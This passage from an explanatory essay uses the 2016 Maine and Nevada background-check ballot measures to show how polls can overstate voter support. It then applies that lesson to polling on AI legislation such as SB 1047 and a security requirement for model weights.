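Polls may also overstate the support a proposal would keep in an actual vote. In November 2016, voters in Maine and Nevada decided whether to require background checks on most private gun sales, a policy that more than 80% of Americans supported in national polls. Maine's measure failed with about 48% in favour, and Nevada's passed with just over 50%, a margin of fewer than 10,000 votes.

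Polls in the two states had pointed to comfortable wins. In Maine, about six in ten likely voters supported the measure in September, and support fell as the vote approached. Nate Cohn of The New York Times later estimated, based on national opinion, that support should have been above 80% in each state, more than 30 points higher than the result.

Supporters outspent opponents in both states, so hostile advertising alone does not explain the results. Opponents focused on details that poll questions leave out, such as whether a hunter could lend a rifle to a friend without a background check. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure also tend to vote no. Nevada's measure passed, but the FBI declined to run the checks, the state's attorney general called the law unenforceable, and nothing took effect until after the legislature passed a replacement in 2019.

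Ballot measures can pass even when they get less support than polls suggest. Washington State passed a background-check measure with 59% in 2014, and Californians approved checks on ammunition buyers with 63% in 2016. Cohn found that both fell well short of what the polls implied, but their polling support was high enough that they still passed.

In AIPI's September 2024 poll on SB 1047, the bill's lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as the survey went on, which may be a sign of a similar decline. If a campaign shifted opinion by that much, a majority of decided voters would still be in favour. But a drop like the one in Maine or Nevada would take support for a security requirement from the 70% AIPI found to below half.

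Guns differ from AI in ways that could push the result in either direction. An AI security requirement would apply to a few companies and not to voters' own property, so it might provoke less public opposition. But a campaign might also change more minds, because few Americans have yet heard arguments about how a company should guard its model weights, while many had settled views on gun laws after decades of debate before 2016.
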